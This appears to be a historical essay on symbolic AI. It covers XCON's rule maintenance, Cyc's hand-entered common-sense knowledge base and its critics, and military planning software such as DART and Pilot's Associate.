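Stephen Polit of DEC gave a count of XCON's rules in a 1983 talk, which he published as *R1 And Beyond*. Another count, from a 1984 paper by McDermott and DEC's Judith Bachant, appears in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the count for 1987.

| Date | Rules | Source |
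|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Two of these figures conflict with others. McDermott's 1980 paper gives 772 rules for June of that year, of which only 480 were about configuration. He was probably counting the old version of the program, because the 500 rules are from a version written in a newer rule language. The two figures for 1983 may differ because the program was growing quickly, or because the counting methods differed.

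According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving $25 million a year. Most accounts repeat these figures, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook puts the savings at $40 million a year by 1986. Both savings figures are estimates, and either amount would have paid for a large maintenance staff. XCON was a commercial success despite its maintenance problem.

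### Half the rules changed every year

Soloway and colleagues report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Growth in the number of rules explains only a small part of this. Between the end of 1983 and 1987, XCON gained about 800 rules a year, if KubeDojo's figure is right. Even if each addition counts as a change, about three quarters of the changes were to rules that DEC already had or was replacing. DEC kept introducing processors and options, each with its own constraints, and extended XCON to machines that the first version did not cover. As a result, a rule that was correct when an expert stated it could be wrong a year later.

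DEC therefore had to keep paying people to maintain XCON's knowledge. The first version took less than one person-year to build, but in 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 people to run and extend the program. Five worked on the rules and three on component data. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language, and the group needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain XCON alone. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people for this work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

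Interactions between rules can also make each change take more work as the program grows. In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually see which instruction comes next. XCON's interpreter compared all the rules with the working memory on every cycle, so a new rule could take effect wherever its conditions held. Suppose one rule places any module in a free slot, and an engineer adds a more specific rule that reserves the slot next to a hot module. The new rule takes precedence whenever both match, including in situations the engineer did not consider. The reserved slot may then prevent a third rule from matching several steps later, in a part of the configuration unrelated to heat.

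Rule programmers complained of such faults. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, lists rules that match when they should not, rules that run in the wrong order, and programs whose behaviour is hard to change. McDermott's count of possible successors gives a rough idea of how far a change can spread. With three possible successors to each rule, a change could affect three rules at the next step, nine at the second and 27 at the third. The division into subtasks kept most changes well below these numbers.

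In 1981, when XCON had about 850 rules, McDermott was still optimistic. He reported that programmers had added two large, unplanned capabilities, one for incomplete orders and one for customers with special requirements, with virtually no change to existing rules. Soloway and colleagues gave a much less favourable assessment when XCON had 6,200 rules. One of them, Bachant, had helped to extend the program at DEC. The two assessments are compatible if additions are easy while a rule base is small and each one makes the next slightly harder.

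### Two rewrites

In 1980 McDermott's group spent about four person-months rewriting XCON in OPS5, the successor to its original rule language, OPS4. The rewritten program did more with about a third fewer rules. Some of the reduction came from the better language and some from dropping the goal tests, but about 150 rules disappeared because the programmers merged redundant ones and found generalisations. McDermott thought that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable and tended to produce a convoluted rule base. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

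DEC's second attempt was RIME, a new rule language in which it began writing XCON's successor. The name stands for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". XCON's rules mixed conditions that described computers with conditions that made the rules run in the right order, and only an experienced maintainer could tell them apart. RIME made the order of work visible by dividing a decision into standard steps, such as proposing candidates, eliminating unsuitable ones and applying the remaining one. A maintainer with a new constraint on disk drives would know that it belonged among the rules for eliminating candidates.

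Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing XCON's successor, so their paper cannot show whether changes became easier in daily use. RIME's design could reduce the work per change but not the number of changes, because a new disk drive requires new knowledge in any rule language.

### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Before XCON went into service, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had drawn attention to how much work it took to give a program knowledge. In the 1960s he and his colleagues began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. They found that its performance depended much more on how much chemistry it contained than on how it reasoned. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors never used it routinely, although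 in a blind test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five faculty specialists.

If such programs work because of their knowledge, the difficulty of obtaining it limits what they can do. Usually, a computer scientist sat with an expert and extracted knowledge a piece at a time, a procedure Feigenbaum described as slow and expensive. In 1980 he called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck problem in artificial intelligence.

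XCON supports this claim only in part. The experts did find it hard to state what they knew, but a few months of showing them the program's mistakes produced a usable system. Maintaining the rules afterwards took more work, and better interviews would not have prevented it. DENDRAL had less of this problem because molecules break apart the same way from year to year. The law, like DEC's catalogue, keeps changing. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislatures amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and they blame the resulting maintenance problems for the limited use of legal expert systems.

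XCON also had no underlying knowledge from which a program could derive new rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, distinguish systems that reason from basic facts, which were then too slow for large practical problems, from systems that apply ready-made tactics obtained from experts. XCON was the second kind. Its rules specified where a module goes but not why, so people had to work out what each new product implied for the rules.

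### Why the boom ended

XCON helped start a boom. Polit dates the surge of publicity to about 1982, when Japan had put AI at the centre of its Fifth Generation computing project and American companies were looking for their own uses for it. According to Russell and Norvig, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, by which time DEC had 40 expert systems in use and the chemical company DuPont had 100. Soon afterwards, many companies that sold expert-system tools shrank or disappeared.

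One explanation is that many of these companies built their products for Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when ordinary workstations became able to do the same work for less money. This explains what happened to many suppliers, but not what happened to the programs. XCON ran on DEC's own VAX computers and had the same maintenance problem.

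Overselling is another explanation for the decline of expert systems. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among established researchers, who feared that expectations were too high and that disappointment would destroy the field's funding. There is some evidence that fewer systems were in use than the publicity implied. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to have gone into operation. This is hard to reconcile with the number of systems reported for DEC and DuPont, unless most of those were small or arrived within the following year.

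Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* attributes the decline of expert systems mainly to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Gruber, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem in the 1980s, adds that businesses chose programs built on relational databases, which store facts in tables, because tables are much easier to build and maintain. An expert system can draw conclusions that a table cannot, but many businesses did not need those conclusions enough to pay for the upkeep. Their preference for databases therefore came largely from the same difficulty of building and maintaining rules. At a 2018 meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), pioneers of expert systems discussed company leadership, market size, support, scalability and the difficulty of capturing expertise in their session on the decline, but did not settle on a single cause.

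Of the possible explanations, XCON's records best support maintenance, but they do not show that DEC would have done better with a learned system. After the 1980s, people still wrote configuration models by hand. Stumptner and Albert (2009), in *Proceedings of the IJCAI–09 Workshop on Configuration*, describe a move from expert systems to constraint satisfaction and description logics, both symbolic methods. With constraints, people state which combinations of parts are allowed and a general program finds one, so nobody has to write rules about what to do next. This removes much of the interaction between rules that made XCON hard to change, but people still have to write the facts about each product.

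A neural network trained on DEC's past orders would have contained as little information about a newly released disk drive as the river-crossing network contains about the drain plug. A language model might now draft the new drive's constraints from its manual, which would reduce the work of each change, but the catalogue would still keep changing. Common sense changes much more slowly than a product catalogue, and in 1984 the Cyc project set out to write it down once, for all later systems to use.

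## Cyc: encoding common sense to cure brittleness

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford University, began the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to write down everyday knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, in a form that any program could use. He thought this would cure the brittleness of expert systems. He also expected it to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that DEC had encountered with XCON, because a program that already contained general knowledge would need less explanation of each new fact.

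### Brittle programs

In 1983, John McCarthy described how MYCIN, the Stanford program for recommending antibiotics, responded when a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would eventually kill the bacteria, but cholera patients can die of dehydration within days, and MYCIN had no rule about replacing fluids.

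Lenat's team liked to tell another story, about a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Someone entered the reddish spots on a rusty car, and the program diagnosed measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from the Cyc project, gives examples of knowledge such a program lacks, including the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

A program for understanding stories failed in a similar way. It represented "X fell" as gravity carrying X downward, and it had a rule that anyone who fell into a river drowned if they could not swim and had no friends to rescue them. When a character fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity had fallen in too. Since gravity could not swim and had no friends, the program concluded that gravity had drowned.

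The rusty car example is weak evidence by itself, since nobody consults a dermatology program about a car, and one extra rule would exclude cars. The cholera case is more damaging because the question was within MYCIN's field, and the answer gave the doctor no sign that it was incomplete.

### Why hand entry had to come first

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people cope with unexpected cases by falling back on increasingly general knowledge as their specialised knowledge fails. This includes both the kind of facts an encyclopedia contains and the common sense it assumes its readers have. People also use specific knowledge from unrelated fields by analogy. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it.

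The same store of knowledge would make it easier to add more. Builders of expert systems already saved time by copying an existing rule and editing the copy. A program with a few hundred entries seldom has a close match to copy, but in a very large one, someone describing Britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter and change only what differed.

Lenat had tried to make programs learn without such a store. His program AM (1976) started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and it rediscovered prime numbers before it stopped producing interesting results. A successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. With much help from Lenat it won a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it too eventually stopped producing interesting results. He concluded that learning happens close to what the learner already knows, so a program with little knowledge soon stops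 learning.

Lenat thought that reading had the same problem. In *CYC*, a progress report from ten years later, Lenat (1995) gives the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that knowing a little about police and demonstrators made them trivial. He concluded that a program would need common sense before it could acquire common sense from text, so people would have to enter the first million or so statements by hand.

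The 1985 plan was to represent about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type, and then hire 10 to 50 people to add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. Most articles were one paragraph long. Assuming each person added a paragraph a day, Lenat and colleagues estimated that data entry would take about 150 person-years, mostly between 1988 and 1993.

The first article the Cyc team encoded was three sentences about coke, the fuel made from coal. They encoded both what it stated and what its author had assumed: that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for use at another time or place, and that people run an industrial process only if its products are worth more than its inputs. Ambiguity slowed the work further. They found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes have small wings, depending on whether "small" meant small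 in absolute size, relative to the rest of the bird, or compared with the proportions of other water birds.

### Deriving the exceptions to a rule

To show what general knowledge could add to a medical expert system, Lenat and colleagues used a simple rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has *x*. The rule fails if *x* is something people lie about, such as a family history of insanity. An ordinary expert system represents "asked in interview" only as a function that returns yes, no or unknown, so somebody has to notice the wrong diagnoses and add exceptions one at a time.

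In Cyc, the expert first has to connect each term to something already in the system. Asking in an interview becomes a kind of querying, which is a kind of two-way communication, and querying also involves remembering. Each concept had a frame, a record with labelled slots. In simplified form, the relevant frames contain these constraints:

```
Communicating(a, b, c)     a communicates c to b
  constraints:  b can understand what a communicates
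                a wants to communicate c to b

Remembering(a, c)          a recalls c
  constraint:   a's memory of c is accurate
```

Suppose the program needs all the ways in which an interview question can fail. The frame for interviews has no such entry, so the program looks up how to compute one. The definition tells it to collect the ways that each step of the action can fail. The program assembles the steps from the more general frames: the doctor communicates a question, the patient recalls the answer, the patient communicates it, and the doctor remembers it. None of these frames lists failures either, but there is a definition for those too, which is to negate the constraints. After filling in the doctor and the patient, the program has six exceptions:

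- The patient did not understand the question.
- The doctor did not want to ask the true question.
- The doctor misunderstood the reply.
- The patient did not want to give the true answer.
- The patient remembered wrongly.
- The doctor remembered the answer wrongly.

The program can then use the fact that patients receive a service from doctors to treat the second exception as unlikely.

This partly answers the qualification problem, since nobody wrote a list of exceptions for this rule. The same constraints on communication would apply to a rule about police interviews or customer surveys. But somebody still had to think of the constraints, and Lenat and colleagues conceded that no script for a real action is ever complete. With the few frames in their example, the program could not derive that the patient might be deaf and the doctor might mistake silence for "I don't know".

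### Contexts and specialised reasoners

Frames were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or "Israel believes the US wanted Arafat to receive the prize". By 1995 Cyc's developers had replaced frames with CycL, a language based on first-order logic with some extensions. Its basic unit is the assertion, such as `(#$isa #$Socrates #$Human)`, which states that Socrates is human. A variable such as `?X` lets a rule apply to everything of a given kind.

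One general assertion can replace many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, which make roughly a million pairs. Its developers wrote that any two occupations are more or less independent unless one is a special case of the other, and then added about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors". They therefore did not have to write a separate statement for each pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons.

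Most common-sense statements have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. Cyc handles this by putting each assertion into a context, or microtheory, a set of assertions that share the same assumptions. One microtheory might assume adequate light and healthy people while another describes a story with vampires, and the two can contradict each other without harm. To use an assertion from one microtheory in another, the program must bring along the assumptions that the two do not share.

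Within a microtheory, most assertions are true only by default. The developers first attached a numerical certainty to each one, but dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and could not keep them consistent. They switched to statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B". When assertions conflict, the program collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

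A person or a rule still has to choose the right microtheory, which brings back the regress of contexts that Dreyfus described. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Jordi Conesa and colleagues, who studied the research version of Cyc that year, reported that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to find the right one for a new assertion.

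The size and expressiveness of the language also made reasoning slow. Lenat gave up completeness, meaning that Cyc may fail to find a conclusion that follows from its assertions. Its developers added specialised reasoners that each handle one kind of problem quickly, such as whether two categories can overlap. There were two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Each posts its results to a shared workspace for others to build on. The developers meant the most general reasoner to be the last resort, but they turned it off in 2010 after finding that the system ran faster without it.

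### Forecasts and results

In 1995 Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp. The figures in the table come from his papers, his interviews and the company.

| Date | Assertions | Forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | just started | encyclopedia finished in about ten years |
| 1995 | about 1 million | learning by reading to take off within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, with help from internet users |
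| 2015 | about 15 million | hand entry 95% complete |
| about 2022 | about 30 million | none found |

By about 2022, Cyc had taken some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. The labour was 13 times the 1985 estimate, although that estimate covered only data entry for the encyclopedia. In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as essentially done, apart from specialised knowledge for particular fields. The hand entry was meant to enable Cyc to learn by itself from ordinary text, which it has never begun to do.

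Lenat estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would produce about three million rules, so most of Cyc's 30 million assertions must be simpler statements, such as individual facts. In 1995 Cyc contained about 10,000 assertions for each person-year spent, and by 2022 the average was about 15,000. Under the theory, each addition should have made the next one much easier, which would have raised output by far more than half over 27 years. Additions did take considerably less work after about 2015, but by then much of the work consisted of formalising knowledge for particular customers, which companies had often already written down.

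Cycorp found paying customers. In 2005 about half of its revenue came from US government agencies. Between 2004 and 2008 it ran a database on terrorism with more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, used Cyc from 2007 to turn researchers' questions about heart operations into formal database queries. Lenat later reported that this required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already in the system. If accurate, the 95% figure is the best evidence that general knowledge could be reused, but it comes from the company itself and was not compared with results from a system built only for the hospital.

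Independent tests of Cyc are scarce. In 2003 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded Project Halo, in which Cycorp and two other teams encoded part of a school chemistry syllabus and their programs then took an exam on it. Cycorp's program did not come first, despite having far more general knowledge. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Outside organisations had evaluated it privately but not released the results.

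A good test, which Lenat and colleagues had proposed in 1985, was to connect Cyc to expert systems and measure how much they improved. But they also wrote that if the programs did not improve, Cyc might still be too small, so a poor result could not count against the theory until the project was finished. Cyc also still produced odd conclusions as it grew. When asked how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, which is in a desert, it once generated a plan that used a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives.

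### McDermott's critique of pure reason

Cyc was one of two large attempts to write down common sense. The other was naive physics, the name Patrick Hayes gave to the field when he called in 1978 for an all-out effort to formalise everyday knowledge in first-order logic, beginning with how ordinary people understand the physical world. Hayes wanted researchers to work out the content before deciding how a program would use it, whereas Cyc's developers always had a running program.

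Drew McDermott (1987) rejected this approach, which he had once supported, in *A critique of pure reason*. In a review, Han Reichgelt (1987) listed him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had taken what McDermott called the logicist position.

McDermott's argument starts with the problem of testing axioms. If a researcher writes a hundred axioms about liquids but no program to use them, the only way to check the axioms is to ask whether they imply the conclusions that people draw about liquids. This test works only if people's conclusions follow by deduction, which means that they must be true whenever the premises are. He thought that most of them do not follow this way.

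One example is inferring why a soda cup is empty. The axioms might state that a cup becomes empty when somebody drinks its contents, but they do not imply that somebody drank from this one, because it could have leaked. A person chooses the most likely explanation, which takes more than deduction. Similarly, people usually adopt plans that they cannot prove will work. If the axioms fail to imply what a person would conclude, the researcher cannot tell whether the axioms are at fault or the conclusion was never a deduction. McDermott concluded that a theory of what people know needs a theory of how they use that knowledge, and that researchers would have to write programs to develop the second.

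He also considered several ways to rescue the logicist position. One was to add default reasoning to deduction, but he objected that the available logics gave the wrong answer to the problem of the loaded gun.

McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) respond point by point to a draft of McDermott's paper. McCarthy agreed that explaining the cup takes more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. He divided planning into two steps. In the first, a person does something very like proving that the plan works within a model of the situation. This is the only step the delivery planner took. In the second, the person decides that the model fits the world well enough, which takes other kinds of reasoning.

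McCarthy was less protective of naive physics. He thought Hayes was on the wrong track and had burdened most everyday reasoning with an unnecessary formalism based on regions of space and time. He also admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, because no formalism was general enough. But he reported that his group had solved the problem of the gun in two ways. He wrote that logicists would carry on until somebody found a much better method that was not logic in disguise.

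Lawrence Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* makes that last condition harder to apply. Birnbaum observed that any computational scheme for representing knowledge, even a neural network, is a form of logic in a broad sense. Logicism is a distinct position only if it insists on sound deduction, the claim that McDermott attacked.

David Israel of SRI also wanted to settle what the position was, and in *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987) he first asked "What is logicism?" He teased McDermott as a disillusioned believer who was still too reasonable to turn against logic altogether. In 1980, Israel had criticised an earlier logic for default reasoning, which McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, for treating a question about what it is sensible to believe as a question about proof.

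Doyle accepted most of McDermott's criticism. From the fact that a truck is in Paris, a program can validly deduce that the truck is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese, and endless other useless conclusions. Doyle (1987) pointed out in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that the deductions worth making depend on what the reasoner wants, so two agents with the same beliefs can be intelligent or stupid depending on their motivations. Reasoning is therefore something an agent does for a purpose, and a default is a preference for making a certain assumption.

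But Doyle thought McDermott was too pessimistic in concluding that researchers had no choice but to start programming. In his view, they could still write a specification first, if it covered preferences and plans as well as facts. A program's procedures usually embody preferences too, but much less clearly than a written statement would. XCON's preference for completing customers' orders, for example, was spread over its rules.

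Cyc avoided part of McDermott's objection. For each article, the 1985 plan required the team to write questions that a reader with common sense could answer, put them to the program, and add whatever knowledge was missing when it got one wrong. This tested the axioms, although the same people wrote both the axioms and the questions. Cyc also used defaults and weighed arguments, which amounted to admitting that deduction from premises taken as certain was not enough.

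### Why Cyc fell short

Many AI researchers regard the whole approach as a mistake. Machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI, and Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues more generally against building in human knowledge. Cyc's record supports a narrower conclusion. Evidence from language models supports one of Lenat's two claims and contradicts the other.

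Lenat was right that programs fail for lack of general knowledge. Current language models normally mention fluids when asked about cholera and suggest rust when asked about spots on a car. But they learned this mostly by predicting the next word of text, which Lenat thought would not work without a large knowledge base entered by hand. His example about the police and the demonstrators is a variant of a 1972 sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that became the pattern for a public test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In 2019 a language model trained further on similar puzzles answered about 90% of the test's questions correctly. Davis, Marcus and others later argued that programs could pass the test without common sense. That is a fair objection to the test, but Lenat had claimed that statistics could not resolve such sentences at all.

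Lack of money is a weaker explanation. In 2001 Lenat estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million things, and entering that many at Cyc's average rate would have taken about 6,700 person-years, over three times what the project used. But he considered the general part finished at 15 million assertions, so lack of money does not explain why learning did not begin then.

Cycorp's secrecy explains more about Cyc's reputation than about its results. The company offered a partial version, OpenCyc, from 2001 until 2017. It stopped offering researchers a fuller version around 2019. Outsiders found the system hard to use, and Cycorp did not enter it in public benchmarks. More openness might have produced more applications and better tests, but it is not clear that it would have made the program learn, because Cycorp's own staff had the complete system throughout.

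In 2023, shortly before Lenat's death, he and Marcus argued that Cyc's contents were still useful when combined with language models. A language model could propose new assertions and translate between English and CycL, and Cyc could check the model's statements or generate true sentences to train the model on. Cyc can show the assertions behind each answer, so a person can find and correct a false one. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer.

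Lenat and Marcus reported no experiment with such a combination. How well it would work depends partly on the translation, because a valid deduction from a mistranslated sentence can still be wrong. It also depends on coverage, since Cyc can reject a false statement only if its assertions bear on the subject. Checking with Cyc would make the cholera patient safer only if someone had entered the fact about fluids, and the language model is now more likely than Cyc to contain that fact.

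## Military logistics and factory planners that went into service

While Lenat's team tried to write down everyday knowledge, other groups modeled a single job, such as moving an army to a port or feeding paper through a printer. Several of their programs went into service. The best known is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the US military used during the 1991 Gulf War.

### Moving an army to Saudi Arabia

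After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent about half a million people and their equipment to the Gulf. US Transportation Command, which runs the military's long-distance transport, had to work out whether its ships and aircraft could deliver them in time.

The plan for such a deployment is a database of movement requirements. One requirement might state that a tank company's vehicles will be ready to load in Germany on day 20, will leave by sea from Bremerhaven, and must reach the Saudi port of Dammam between day 40 and day 45. The *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), the fullest technical account of the software, treats 7,000 requirements as a medium-sized plan and 40,000 as a large one.

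Before DART, planners kept this data on central computers, where it was slow to view and edit, and ran separate simulations to check it. Days often passed between running a simulation and changing the plan in response. According to Berliner and colleagues, writing or revising a plan often took longer than the crisis it was for.

Hedberg (2002) reports that Ted Kral, a programme manager at the research company BBN, had the idea for DART as the deployment was getting under way. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, already had a programme on automated planning, and its contractors turned to the Transportation Command's immediate needs. On 30 October 1990, the Command issued a description of how it would use the software, followed by a functional specification on 10 November. The first user manual and test report are dated 16 November.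 Staff at the Transportation Command and US European Command used DART that winter, and their complaints and requests shaped the later versions.

### What DART computed and what people decided

DART copied a plan from the central system into a database on a workstation. A planner could then retrieve all requirements that met some condition, such as cargo leaving one port after a certain date, and change them with one command. About 30 ready-made queries checked for common mistakes, including dates in the wrong order, identical departure and arrival ports, and air cargo that no aircraft could carry.

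The planner next specified how many ships and aircraft of each type were available, which ports could be used, and whether the Suez Canal was open. DART then offered two simulations for estimating when everything would arrive. One of them, RAPIDSIM, took the requirements roughly in order of their latest permitted arrival. For each one, it compared the fastest free ship with any partly loaded ship bound for the same port and put as much cargo as possible on whichever would arrive first. It repeated this until it had moved all the cargo or reached the end of the simulated period, normally 120 days.

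The other simulation, PFE, modeled the deployment day by day and used a rule to decide when each ship sailed. With the usual settings, a ship left on the second or third day of loading only if it was at least 75% full. On the fourth day 37.5% was enough, and on the fifth 25%. After ten days it left with whatever it had.

Graphs then showed the tons delivered by each date against the tons due. If the tanks were going to arrive a week late, a person decided whether to send them earlier, find more ships or accept the delay, and ran the simulation again.

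Very little of this was AI planning. Both simulations assigned cargo by fixed rules and did not search through alternative plans. DART's designers intended to add a component that would turn a list of major forces into a full set of movement requirements, but they had not integrated it by December 1992. Berliner and colleagues blamed the slowness of the old methods mainly on a lack of workstations, modern databases and graphical displays, all of which businesses and universities already had.

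Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a history of DARPA's work in the field, call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI. (Richard Fikes had helped design STRIPS.) They describe DART as a combination of databases and expert analysis routines for checking plans that people had written, and report that it cut the time for a feasibility estimate from four days to a few hours. The improvement was probably real, but it is better evidence for fast simulation and good displays than for symbolic planning.

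The required arrival dates in DART are explicit goals that a planner can read and edit. RAPIDSIM uses them to decide which cargo goes first, but if cargo is still late, the software only reports the delay, and a person has to change the plan.

### Did DART repay 30 years of research?

The best-known claim about DART comes from Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time. In Hedberg's account, Reis said that within a few months DART had paid back all of DARPA's investment in AI over 30 years. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cites a broader claim from a US government report of August 1994, that DART had repaid everything the US government had invested in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years.

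That report was the Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. It relied on a questionnaire and expert advice, which can record what people believe about a saving but cannot measure it. An example of federal research paying for itself many times over also suited the report's main argument. *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995) summarises that argument as a warning that the United States was losing its lead in AI because companies were slow to commercialise it and federal funding was falling.

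No published calculation seems to support either version. It would need to establish what the research had cost and what the deployment would have cost without DART. Fikes and Garvey put DARPA's commitment to one programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, at $1 billion over ten years from 1983, although it paid for computer hardware as well as AI. The cost of a deployment without DART is harder to estimate. The build-up began three months before the first version of DART was ready, so the software could have saved money only on later movements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* describes the Gulf War system as "mass-based", meaning that the military held large stocks so that troops would not run out, rather than economising on supplies. DART may still have saved ships and flights, but nobody appears to have published how many.

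DARPA's own records are little help in checking Reis's remark. When DARPA (1997) surveyed the technologies it had passed on to the armed forces, its staff found much of the documentation unavailable. Their list of selected successes, arranged by service, has no entry for DART, perhaps because the Transportation Command belongs to no single service. Reis's remark is best treated as an informed guess by an official who had reason to be enthusiastic.

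### SIPE-2, O-Plan and the tools that reached users

DART was the first demonstration project of the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, which DARPA ran with an Air Force laboratory. Austin Tate puts the initiative's research budget at about $66 million between 1989 and 1998. Part of this money went to programs that wrote plans themselves. David Wilkins developed SIPE-2 at SRI, and Tate's group at the University of Edinburgh developed O-Plan. Both used hierarchical task networks, hand-written recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action.

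SRI used SIPE-2 in a system called SOCAP, which drafted plans for military operations. A user described the threats and objectives, and the planner chose forces and actions to meet them. O-Plan's best-known test problem was evacuating civilians from an imaginary island, Pacifica, by truck and helicopter. Researchers also applied planners from the initiative to oil spills, fires, and search and rescue.

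Fikes and Garvey write that planners of this kind have served in a variety of applications, but that the initiative's most directly deployable products were schedulers. A scheduler assigns times and resources to a given list of tasks, whereas a planner also has to work out what the tasks are. Their main example is Carnegie Mellon University's Barrel Allocator, which the Air Force's Air Mobility Command used to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. There were usually more missions than aircraft, so no schedule could satisfy every constraint. A human planner who knew that a deadline was soft could relax it and see the resulting schedule.

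The Air Campaign Planning Tool, another successful product, did even less reasoning of its own. It led officers through the steps of writing a plan, tied each step to an objective and pointed out missing parts. The Air Force used it in exercises in Korea and Europe and to plan flights enforcing the no-fly zones over Iraq after the war.

The schedulers were probably easier to put into service because the knowledge they needed was already in records. The Air Force kept lists of its aircraft, crews and missions, but a program that drafts operations also needs tactics, which somebody has to get from officers. Responsibility matters too. Fikes and Garvey doubt that people would trust a fully automatic plan for a complex operation if they hadn't contributed to it.

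Successful demonstrations did not always put a planner into service. From 1996, DARPA's JFACC programme developed software to plan air operations in hours or minutes instead of days. Its demonstrations suggested this was feasible, but most of the results never reached users, because the Air Force would have had to modify or replace software it depended on. A successor called JAGUAR, begun in 2003, ran into the same problem. In 2016, staff at the American air operations centre in Qatar were still planning refuelling flights on a whiteboard.

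### Pilot's Associate

Pilot's Associate, a much more ambitious DARPA project of the 1980s, was meant to be a "virtual crew member" that would advise a fighter pilot during a mission. A history from the Good Science Project describes its design as five cooperating expert systems. Four dealt with mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation and tactics, and the fifth communicated with the pilot. Work on the software began in 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. The companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

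In March 1988, Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. The software handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The managers were not worried because they expected faster computers to close the gap, and hardware did improve about as quickly as they had forecast. After a second demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force began preparing the system for realistic combat conditions. By about 1991 it was clear that the project would not succeed.

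The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose advice to match. A more serious problem was that the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict the positions that would result. In 1991, Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who ran the project at an Air Force laboratory, listed other missing technologies, including ways to reason under uncertainty, model the pilot, and verify that a knowledge-based system worked correctly.

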